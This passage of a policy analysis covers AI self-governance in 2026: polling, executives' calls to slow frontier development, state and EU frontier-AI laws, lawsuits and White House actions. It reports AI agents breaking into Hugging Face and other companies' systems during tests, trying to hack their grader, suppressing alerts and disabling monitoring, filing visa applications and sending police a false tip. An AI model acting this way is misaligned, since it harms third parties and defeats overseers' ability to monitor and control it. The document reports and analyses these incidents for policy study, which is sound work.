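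The industry's technical image may protect it less than one would expect. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) reports a field experiment in which a think tank emailed more than 7,300 state legislators about AI policy. Some messages told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others only introduced the organisation. Stories engaged legislators as much as expert information did. The experiment measured whether legislators followed up on an email, not how they voted, but the result suggests that critics can get legislators' attention without winning a technical argument.

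Public concern about AI rose before the accidents of 2026. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By August 2023 it had risen to 52%, and it was still 51% in 2024 and 50% in June 2025. Most of the change therefore took place within about eight months, in the same period that the White House announced the first voluntary commitments.

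In April and May 2025, Gallup asked American adults more directly whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Pollsters asked comparable questions in September 2026. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,007 likely voters. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC.

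| Poll | When | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | June 2025 | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | 50% concerned, 10% excited, 38% both |
| Gallup | April–May 2025 | Keep safety rules and go slower, or go faster with fewer rules | 80% keep rules, 9% go faster |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 September 2026 | "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
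| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

Between the Gallup poll and the September 2026 polls, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown. Yet the split between safety and speed was almost the same. The polls used different questions and samples, so a shift of several points could have gone undetected. But there is no sign in the figures that the accidents turned a public that had favoured speed towards safety. By contrast, a majority of Americans still approved of new nuclear plants just before Three Mile Island.

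The results also depend on which answers the pollster offers. In *Trump and AI*, 19% of likely voters approved of the president's handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 31% approved and 67% disapproved in the AP-NORC poll. The gaps are similar, at 33 and 36 points. The main difference is that 29% of respondents in the first poll, and 42% of the Republicans among them, answered "not sure". Many people evidently have no firm opinion on AI policy but will give one if a pollster expects it.

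Other polls from the autumn found similar concern about AI. In one, half of voters thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). That is 14 points below AP-NORC's figure later in the month, but AP-NORC polled all adults rather than voters, so the difference doesn't prove that opinion moved. Over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). Most didn't trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interest (Johnson, 2026, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*). At the start of December, a poll by the news site Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

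Distrust of AI companies matters more for self-governance than general worry about AI, because self-governance lets the companies judge their own products. But people give up nothing by choosing "safety" in a poll. Even Gallup's wording, which included slower development, left out consequences such as a lost job or a delayed medical treatment.

### An industry that warns against its own product

When a policy monopoly weakens, its members usually defend the old image while outsiders attack it. Nuclear power lost some of its protection when scientists began to disagree in public. In AI, the chief executives of the companies have joined the critics.

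On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to improve its models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). His first reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build the next generation of AI. He writes that this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. His second reason is the Hugging Face breach, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a swarm that is more capable and no better behaved could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

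When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compares studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger.

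Under what he calls "pacing", companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Training and technical progress would continue. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, a step Anthropic immediately promised to take. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. He concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

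Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". As Berkowitz points out, Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so he was endorsing a business partner. Google DeepMind also joined in, according to the Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026), which called Amodei the most annoying chief executive in the country. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, considered this a rare moment of agreement among the major developers, but noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

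People disagree about how much AI companies' warnings and calls for regulation count as evidence of danger. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) argues that industries don't normally lobby for their own regulation or warn that their products could cause a catastrophe, and that when they do, the debate over whether government should act ought to end. The claim about lobbying is too strong. Economists since George Stigler in the 1970s have argued that established companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and the cigarette maker Philip Morris supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of seeking this kind of advantage, saying that Amodei's essay was a case for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

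The point about catastrophe is harder to dismiss, because a company that only wanted protection from competitors could ask for licences without telling customers and investors that its technology might take over the internet. The warnings could still serve Anthropic's interests, since a reputation for caution attracts staff and some customers. But they also give legislators a reason to block Anthropic's own models, and its head of public policy asked for a law that could block them.

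The White House's allies attacked the warnings. Four days after the essay, David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, told a conference that "the hoax is promoting this idea that humanity is going to be extinct" (quoted in White, *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*). He added that existing rules hold companies responsible for harmful tools, and that any new federal law should make sense. Vice President JD Vance argued that the people giving the warnings should act on them. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, or at least build a defence against it.

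Sacks's remark is about the most extreme version of the fear. Amodei's example, a botnet causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would be a disaster well short of extinction. Someone could find talk of extinction absurd and still want outsiders to test the models.

The executives' warnings weaken the belief that companies have the risks under control, which is part of the image that supports self-governance. But they may strengthen another part of that image, the belief that only the companies understand the technology. Legislators who accept Amodei's account of the danger are relying on his company's knowledge, and will probably rely on it again when they write the rules.

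The speed of AI is now also used to support a different argument. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier essay by Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Supporters of self-governance had long argued that government should stay out because AI moves faster than political institutions. In September, Amodei used the same mismatch to argue that companies should slow down, partly to give the public time to decide how society should use AI.

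### The race with China

The strongest competing image is of a race with China. The argument is that if China will build the same systems anyway, American restraint gives up the lead without making anyone safer. According to Ortutay and Sanders, President Trump opposed a slowdown for this reason. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much AI legislation, said it was "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American companies and expect China to do the same.

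Both sides use this image. Amodei wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead, and Anthropic asked the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who wants to pause the most dangerous research, is one of the few to reject it outright. He told the same conference that this was "not an arms race that you win" and that the United States should try to end it through diplomacy.

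The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan considers the China argument "debunked". In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), she observes that California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January and that many of the world's leading AI companies are still based there. This is a fair reply to people who claimed that even basic transparency rules would surrender the lead. But it is weak evidence about a slowdown, because a slowdown would burden companies far more than publishing a safety framework does, and the law has been in force for only eleven months.

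The public cares less about the AI race than politicians do. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Supporters of the two parties had similar views on human control but differed more on competition with other countries, so support for the image of AI as a race is more partisan.

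AI can also attract attention for reasons other than safety. When members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, in early December, they were angry about chips that had allegedly reached China through another company. Such hearings will raise any count of congressional attention to AI, although stricter export controls would not change the safety commitments. A researcher who counted hearings without coding their subject and tone would wrongly record growing pressure on self-governance.

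### What the midterms showed

The elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats large majorities in both houses of Congress. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Gardner, 2026) distinguishes between AI's part in the campaign, its influence on voters, and the election's effect on policy.

In the US midterm campaign, AI mattered more as an issue than as a tool. Alexander (2026), in *The United States midterms come for AI*, thinks that deepfakes played no major role, while candidates debated AI and took positions on it. A survey reported by Greenwood (2026), in *Voters Aren't Comfortable With the Most Public-Facing Uses of AI In Politics*, found that voters were uncomfortable with the most public uses of AI by campaigns. This discomfort may have discouraged some candidates from advertising their use of AI. Few voters relied on AI either. In AP-NORC's September poll, 21% of adults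 had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to help decide how to vote.

The AI industry's political spending met organised opposition. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused political committees spent $72.3 million, of which $44.4 million came from groups favouring safety rules or opposing the power of AI companies and $27.9 million from the industry's side. The main industry network, Leading the Future, believes that regulation helps China and protects established companies, and wants one federal law to override state laws. Its funders include two prominent venture capitalists, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave another $25 million with his wife. Altman was calling for slower frontier development while Brockman was helping to fund a campaign against the kind of regulation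 that might enforce it.

Two of the groups opposed to the industry targeted eleven candidates, all of whom lost. But a landslide moves many races in the same direction at once, so if most of the targets were Republicans in competitive seats, they might have lost without the advertisements.

The clearest result came from local votes, where 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, quotes a warning by the bank Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. In the 1970s, opponents of nuclear power also used local planning rules to delay plants and raise their costs, well before Congress settled anything. However, the grievances over data centres are mostly about land, electricity and jobs, and a local ban is not a demand for frontier models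 to be tested.

Observers disagree about whether AI changed votes. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Trahan uses such polls to argue that candidates who promised rules on AI won. Hashim thinks AI probably swung few votes, except in some local contests and on the ballot measures.

Hashim is probably right, and the exit poll is compatible with his view. Voters can name several major factors, and a lifelong Democrat worried about AI would have voted for a Democrat anyway. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many people were thinking about frontier safety. AI can decide a vote only if the voter sees a difference between the parties and cares enough to switch. In September, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.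 In a Democratic landslide, almost anything Democrats promised will appear to have been popular, so it isn't surprising that candidates who promised rules won.

The polls and the election suggest that the public now pays more attention to AI but has not reversed its view of it. Americans were uneasy by 2023 and preferred safety rules by 2025, and in 2026 candidates and campaign groups began to compete over the issue. Decision-makers disagree about AI's image. Industry leaders now deny that the companies can manage the risk alone, but the president's advisers and some of the industry's largest donors still defend light regulation. Baumgartner and Jones would expect large change to become more likely once new participants reject the old image, as they now have, but would also expect its defenders to fight back.

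### Whether attention will last

Downs's issue-attention cycle suggests that public interest in AI may not last. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he described how experts first worry about a problem while the public ignores it. The public then becomes alarmed, but the alarm fades once people see what a solution would cost. After that, the problem gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals.

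By this scheme, AI was in the stage of alarm and enthusiasm in late 2026. There has been little debate about the downsides of safety measures. Slower development might delay medical advances and reduce share prices, and a ban on data centres may send construction jobs elsewhere. Support for safety could shrink once people know who would bear these losses and how large they would be.

Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the whole cycle if it had three features, and AI has them only in part. First, most people must not be suffering much from the problem. This is true of frontier accidents, which have so far harmed companies more than individuals, but less true of job losses or electricity bills. Second, the arrangements that cause the problem must benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and those behind AI clearly do. Third, news about the problem must become dull over time.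 AI fits this condition worst, because each new generation of models brings new abilities and often new incidents, and few subjects offer journalists more drama.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, expects no decline in public attention to AI. In *2028*, Lehane (2026) writes that AI is already certain to be the main issue of the next presidential election, but that nobody knows which aspect of it will matter. Attention could therefore remain high while shifting from loss of control to unemployment, chips or children's use of chatbots, and the safety commitments would then not come under pressure.

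The timing is awkward for supporters of a federal law because the new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, almost four months after the September alarm. That delay doesn't rule out a law, since Congress took longer to act after the Exxon Valdez spill. But it had a long-debated bill to pass then, whereas the leading frontier AI bills are only months old.

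## Rules made by states, Europe and the courts

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs have also taken AI companies to court. These are venue shifts, and a series of similar shifts helped end the American nuclear industry's policy monopoly in the 1970s. The voluntary commitments are in danger only if governments or courts take decisions away from the companies. If legislators mostly write the companies' promises into law, the commitments may become more stable.

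### Three states with nearly the same law

California's first attempt was much more ambitious than the laws that followed. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, placed duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and commissioned the expert report that later recommended "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then introduced Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called "very light-touch". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

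Other states also scaled back their proposals. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that new state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

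New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Illinois followed on 6 July. The table draws on the three statutes and a comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

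| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
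| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about new models and report critical incidents, but the penalty clauses in the California and New York laws name only large developers.

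In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI counted only three models above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, according to CSIS. That count is probably too low, since companies rarely publish how much computing power they used and Epoch has to estimate it.

The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million a year, and the largest developers bring in many times more. A company could receive several fines, but a developer that expects to earn billions from a new model is unlikely to delay it because of them.

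The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an institution with a stake in the policy, which self-governance has always lacked. The Act sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the developers the office supervises must pay its costs. The office can write further reporting rules without a new law, and it may outlast the public's interest in AI.

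Illinois also requires a developer to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days. The developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. New York's legislators had considered a similar duty and dropped it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California's legislators added one in July 2025 and then removed it.

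In these audits, the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework can pass and still release a dangerous model. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI described this limit to Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. TechNet, an industry group, worried instead that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without any national standards.

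### Which promises became duties

In *SB 53* (2025), California's legislators explicitly built on voluntary practice. The law finds that major developers "have already voluntarily established" the publication of safety frameworks as best practice. It adds that not all of them report consistently enough, so reporting should be mandatory. New York's law repeats the finding almost word for word.

The table matches promises from the White House pledge of 2023 and the Seoul pledge of 2024 with their closest equivalents in SB 53.

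| Voluntary promise | Pledge | Duty of a large developer under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Seoul | Publish one, comply with it and review it every year |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Seoul | Describe how it defines and assesses thresholds |
| Do not develop or deploy a model that can't be kept below them | Seoul | None; it must describe how it reviews safeguards before deployment |
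| Assign responsibility inside the company | Seoul | Describe its internal governance |
| Have outsiders test models before release | White House | Describe its use of outsiders and state how far they were involved |
| Protect unreleased model weights | White House | Describe its security practices |
| Report what models can and can't do | White House | Publish a report with each new frontier model |
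| Share information about dangers with governments | White House | Send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use |

Most of these duties build on existing promises. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* observes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do.

The most common verb in the right-hand column is "describe". California can punish a company for having no security policy or for breaking the one it has, but SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. New York's law is slightly firmer because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. None of the three states requires companies to keep the most demanding promise, which is to stop if a model can't be made safe enough.

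Some duties do not clearly come from the companies' pledges. Developers must report critical incidents. They must also not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. California also protects employees who report serious dangers.

A company may still rewrite its framework without anyone's permission, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing its pause clause on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after the law took effect. The law may even encourage such changes, because a broken promise is now easier to punish if it was precise. Anthropic gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that liability played a part, but every large developer now faces the same incentive.

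In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Before 2026 such a failure would have been at most a broken promise, but it may now be an offence under California's AI safety law. The accusation could test that law, though only the attorney general can bring a case.

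### An incident below the threshold

The Hugging Face breach exposed a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. State officials said it did not meet the law's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

A critical incident under the law usually requires physical injury or a realised catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The only other ground is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models were in a hacking test when they escaped. KQED reported that they "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. A lawyer could argue that the test was not designed to provoke an escape, but would still have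 to show deception and a greater risk of catastrophe.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An incident that the law didn't cover therefore led to pressure to extend it, even from the company responsible.

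### Europe's duties and its voluntary code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers more models and more kinds of harm. Developers of general-purpose models trained with at least about 10²³ operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If the model used at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, its developer must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European AI Office can apply these additional duties to a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough.

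The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for a single violation in the American states.

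The Act's wording is broad, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that explains in detail how to comply. In the summer of 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign get a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, which gives them more legal certainty and less paperwork. Other companies must show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the Commission.

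The Code is therefore less voluntary than the White House pledge. Meta could decline to sign it, but the Act still applies to Meta's models in Europe, as it would to those of a signatory that withdrew.

CSIS explains how the Code treats the most disputed question, whether outsiders must evaluate models. The Act allows internal evaluation, but the Code requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who chaired one of the Code's working groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

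The Code also sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for damage to health, rights, property or the environment. A serious cybersecurity breach must be reported within five days, even if nobody is hurt, so the Code comes closer than SB 53 to covering an incident like the Hugging Face breach. It is less clear how the Code applies to an unreleased model, because the Act's duties cover models on the European market.

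CSIS doubts that Europe simply exported its rules to America, because the same companies, campaigners and academics worked on several frameworks at once. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the Code, and Rishi Bommasani helped lead another of the Code's working groups and wrote part of the California report. CSIS also cites a 2025 Oxford analysis that found the companies' own frameworks closely aligned with the Code. So European law, too, adopted much of what leading developers already said they did.

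### Attempts to overrule the states

Opponents of state regulation have tried to close this venue through federal preemption of state laws. In spring 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the moratorium in July by 99 votes to 1. Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill later that year and failed again.

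The administration then used the powers it already had. According to CSIS, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed limiting AI funding for states with burdensome rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened further funding restrictions. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House published recommendations asking Congress to do it. Congress had not done so by early December 2026, and the main federal frontier AI bills then under discussion would leave stronger state laws in place.

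Supporters of preemption argue that companies can't follow fifty different sets of rules. That is a serious concern for AI regulation in general, since states have introduced hundreds of bills on everything from hiring to chatbots. The argument is less persuasive for frontier safety, where the three states agree on most definitions. Latham & Watkins advises that, apart from the audits, a developer already complying in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois.

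The campaign for preemption doesn't seem to have discouraged the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act the same month that Trump issued his order. In Illinois, SB 315 passed the House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although they would have preferred a federal law. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois committee that the three states could create "a de facto national direction of travel".

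They may already have done so. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the American AI market, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere. In theory, then, the issue moved to the states because action in Washington was blocked, and the attempt to block the states came too late.

### What the court cases could change

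Courts can act under old laws when new ones have gaps. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, began a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in August 2026. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

California's attorney general, Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance (a legal term for something that endangers the community at large) and its safety promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes in the company's practices and take any profits from the risky practices. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)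 calls the tests "unsafe experiments".

If Bonta wins, a judge could tell OpenAI how to test and monitor unreleased models, which no American frontier AI law does. The order would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would have good reason to adopt the same practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

The case could also make companies less open. Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Self-governance depends on companies publishing such findings, and they may publish fewer if prosecutors use them as evidence. But if the courts ignored such admissions, a company could admit to dangerous practices and continue them.

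Private plaintiffs have brought a class action over the same breach. Duball reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed it in San Francisco under a California law against unauthorised computer access. That law applies to people who knowingly enter a system without permission, so the court may have to decide what OpenAI knew while its models were acting on their own. The plaintiffs say the models' autonomy is no excuse, and another California law, Assembly Bill 316, has barred that defence in civil cases since January 2026. A victory for the plaintiffs would make developers pay for harm by models they had not released, and insurers would probably start asking about developers' safeguards.

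Other states' suits mostly concern harm to consumers. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, before the breach, alleging that they knowingly released a harmful product. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) lists claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. Eight more states filed suits in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). If courts treat a chatbot as a product, developers will have a general duty to make it reasonably safe, whatever their frameworks say. But most of these claims involve children, suicide and bad medical advice, so they may have little effect on how companies handle catastrophic risks.

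On 18 September, six days after the heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the executives' public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, but similar public statements don't prove an agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need more evidence.

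Even a weak antitrust case could discourage cooperation, because companies' lawyers will advise against anything that resembles a joint limit on training. Promises that one company makes alone are fairly safe from such cases, but conditional promises, such as Anthropic's plan to follow its industry recommendations if its rivals do, are more exposed. Conditional promises are also the most likely to solve the prisoner's dilemma. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work need not wait for one.

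xAI has sued to block Colorado's AI Act and a California law on disclosing training data. Simpson writes in *xAI v. Bonta* that the California case relies partly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If judges decide that a state can't force a developer to describe its training data, another developer could try the same argument against a mandatory safety framework.

### Slow accumulation, then a cluster of lawsuits

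The legislation accumulated slowly. Just over nine months separated the signing of California's law from that of Illinois's, and the largest step, Europe's, came from an act the Commission proposed in 2021. All of these laws predate OpenAI's 21 July 2026 disclosure of the breach, Illinois's by only 15 days, so they can't be a reaction to it. States imitated one another, which is one sign of a cascade. But each new law left the main safety decisions with the companies, and two leading developers supported the latest one, so this was not a subsystem collapse.

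The legal action after July came much faster. Within four months, California had investigated and sued OpenAI, private plaintiffs had filed the class action, and 15 states had jointly demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. This looks more like a burst, although several suits over one incident don't amount to positive feedback. A ruling against OpenAI might start that feedback if it led more states to sue or legislators to copy the court's order. No court has yet ruled on the main claims, and nuclear power's opponents needed several years of litigation to change the industry's costs.

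State and European law has made it much less likely that developers will abruptly abandon all their safety commitments. A large developer that deleted its safety framework would break the law in California and, if its most capable models were on sale in Europe, would struggle to show that it complied with the AI Act. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could.

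American state laws still allow companies to erode their safety commitments gradually. The laws require a company to have a framework but don't set how strong it must be, so the company can weaken its promises a little each year, publish a justification each time and remain compliant. Readers can at least see the changes, and a court or auditor can hold the company to whatever text remains.

This protection also depends on the federal government, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode state laws without imposing its own duties, American developers would again be free to withdraw their promises at home, and only the European rules would still bind them.

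## How Washington responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, Congress passed neither a general law that could end self-governance nor one that could support it by overriding the states, while the executive branch did a good deal. Four of the largest developers disclosed similar accidents within about three months, which makes the period a useful test of whether accidents end self-governance. This is a single, ongoing case, but the dates are precise enough to separate what the government did after the accidents from what it was already doing.

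### Heavy publicity, little harm

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026. About ten days later, Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding that had left the models with internet access. Meta and Google then confirmed incidents of their own. CNN covered Meta's in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and The Indian Express covered Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

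Anthropic's next disclosure, in October, involved the government. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that one of the company's test models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. An Anthropic model had also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

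No injuries have been reported from these incidents. The State Department processed none of the applications, and an official said that nobody had hacked its systems. But the incidents involved most of the leading American developers, so nobody could blame them on a single careless company. There was also evidence of ignored warnings, which had badly damaged the offshore oil industry's reputation. On 29 September, as Duball notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face breach.

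| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities |
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary testing framework |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic models |
| 26 June | OpenAI restricts the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach |
| Late July to September | Anthropic, Meta and Google disclose similar incidents |
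| Early August | The White House finishes its testing framework but doesn't publish it |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the Joint Commitment; Senator Cruz blocks Senator Warner's bill |
| 9 October | Officials say that companies must report incidents |
| 3 December | The six companies agree to deadlines |

The government's most forceful interventions came in June, before the public knew about any of the accidents.

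### An order about hackers

The government first became alarmed when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company did not release it to the public. Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

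Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company could ask whether its model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days. The company and officials would then choose "trusted partners" to get the model early.

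The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before the developer shares the model with those partners, who usually receive it shortly before the public does. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order doesn't require a company to delay releasing a model, even if officials haven't finished testing it. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, the loudest complaint about that draft was that it would slow American companies in the race with China, and a narrower legal worry was that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement.

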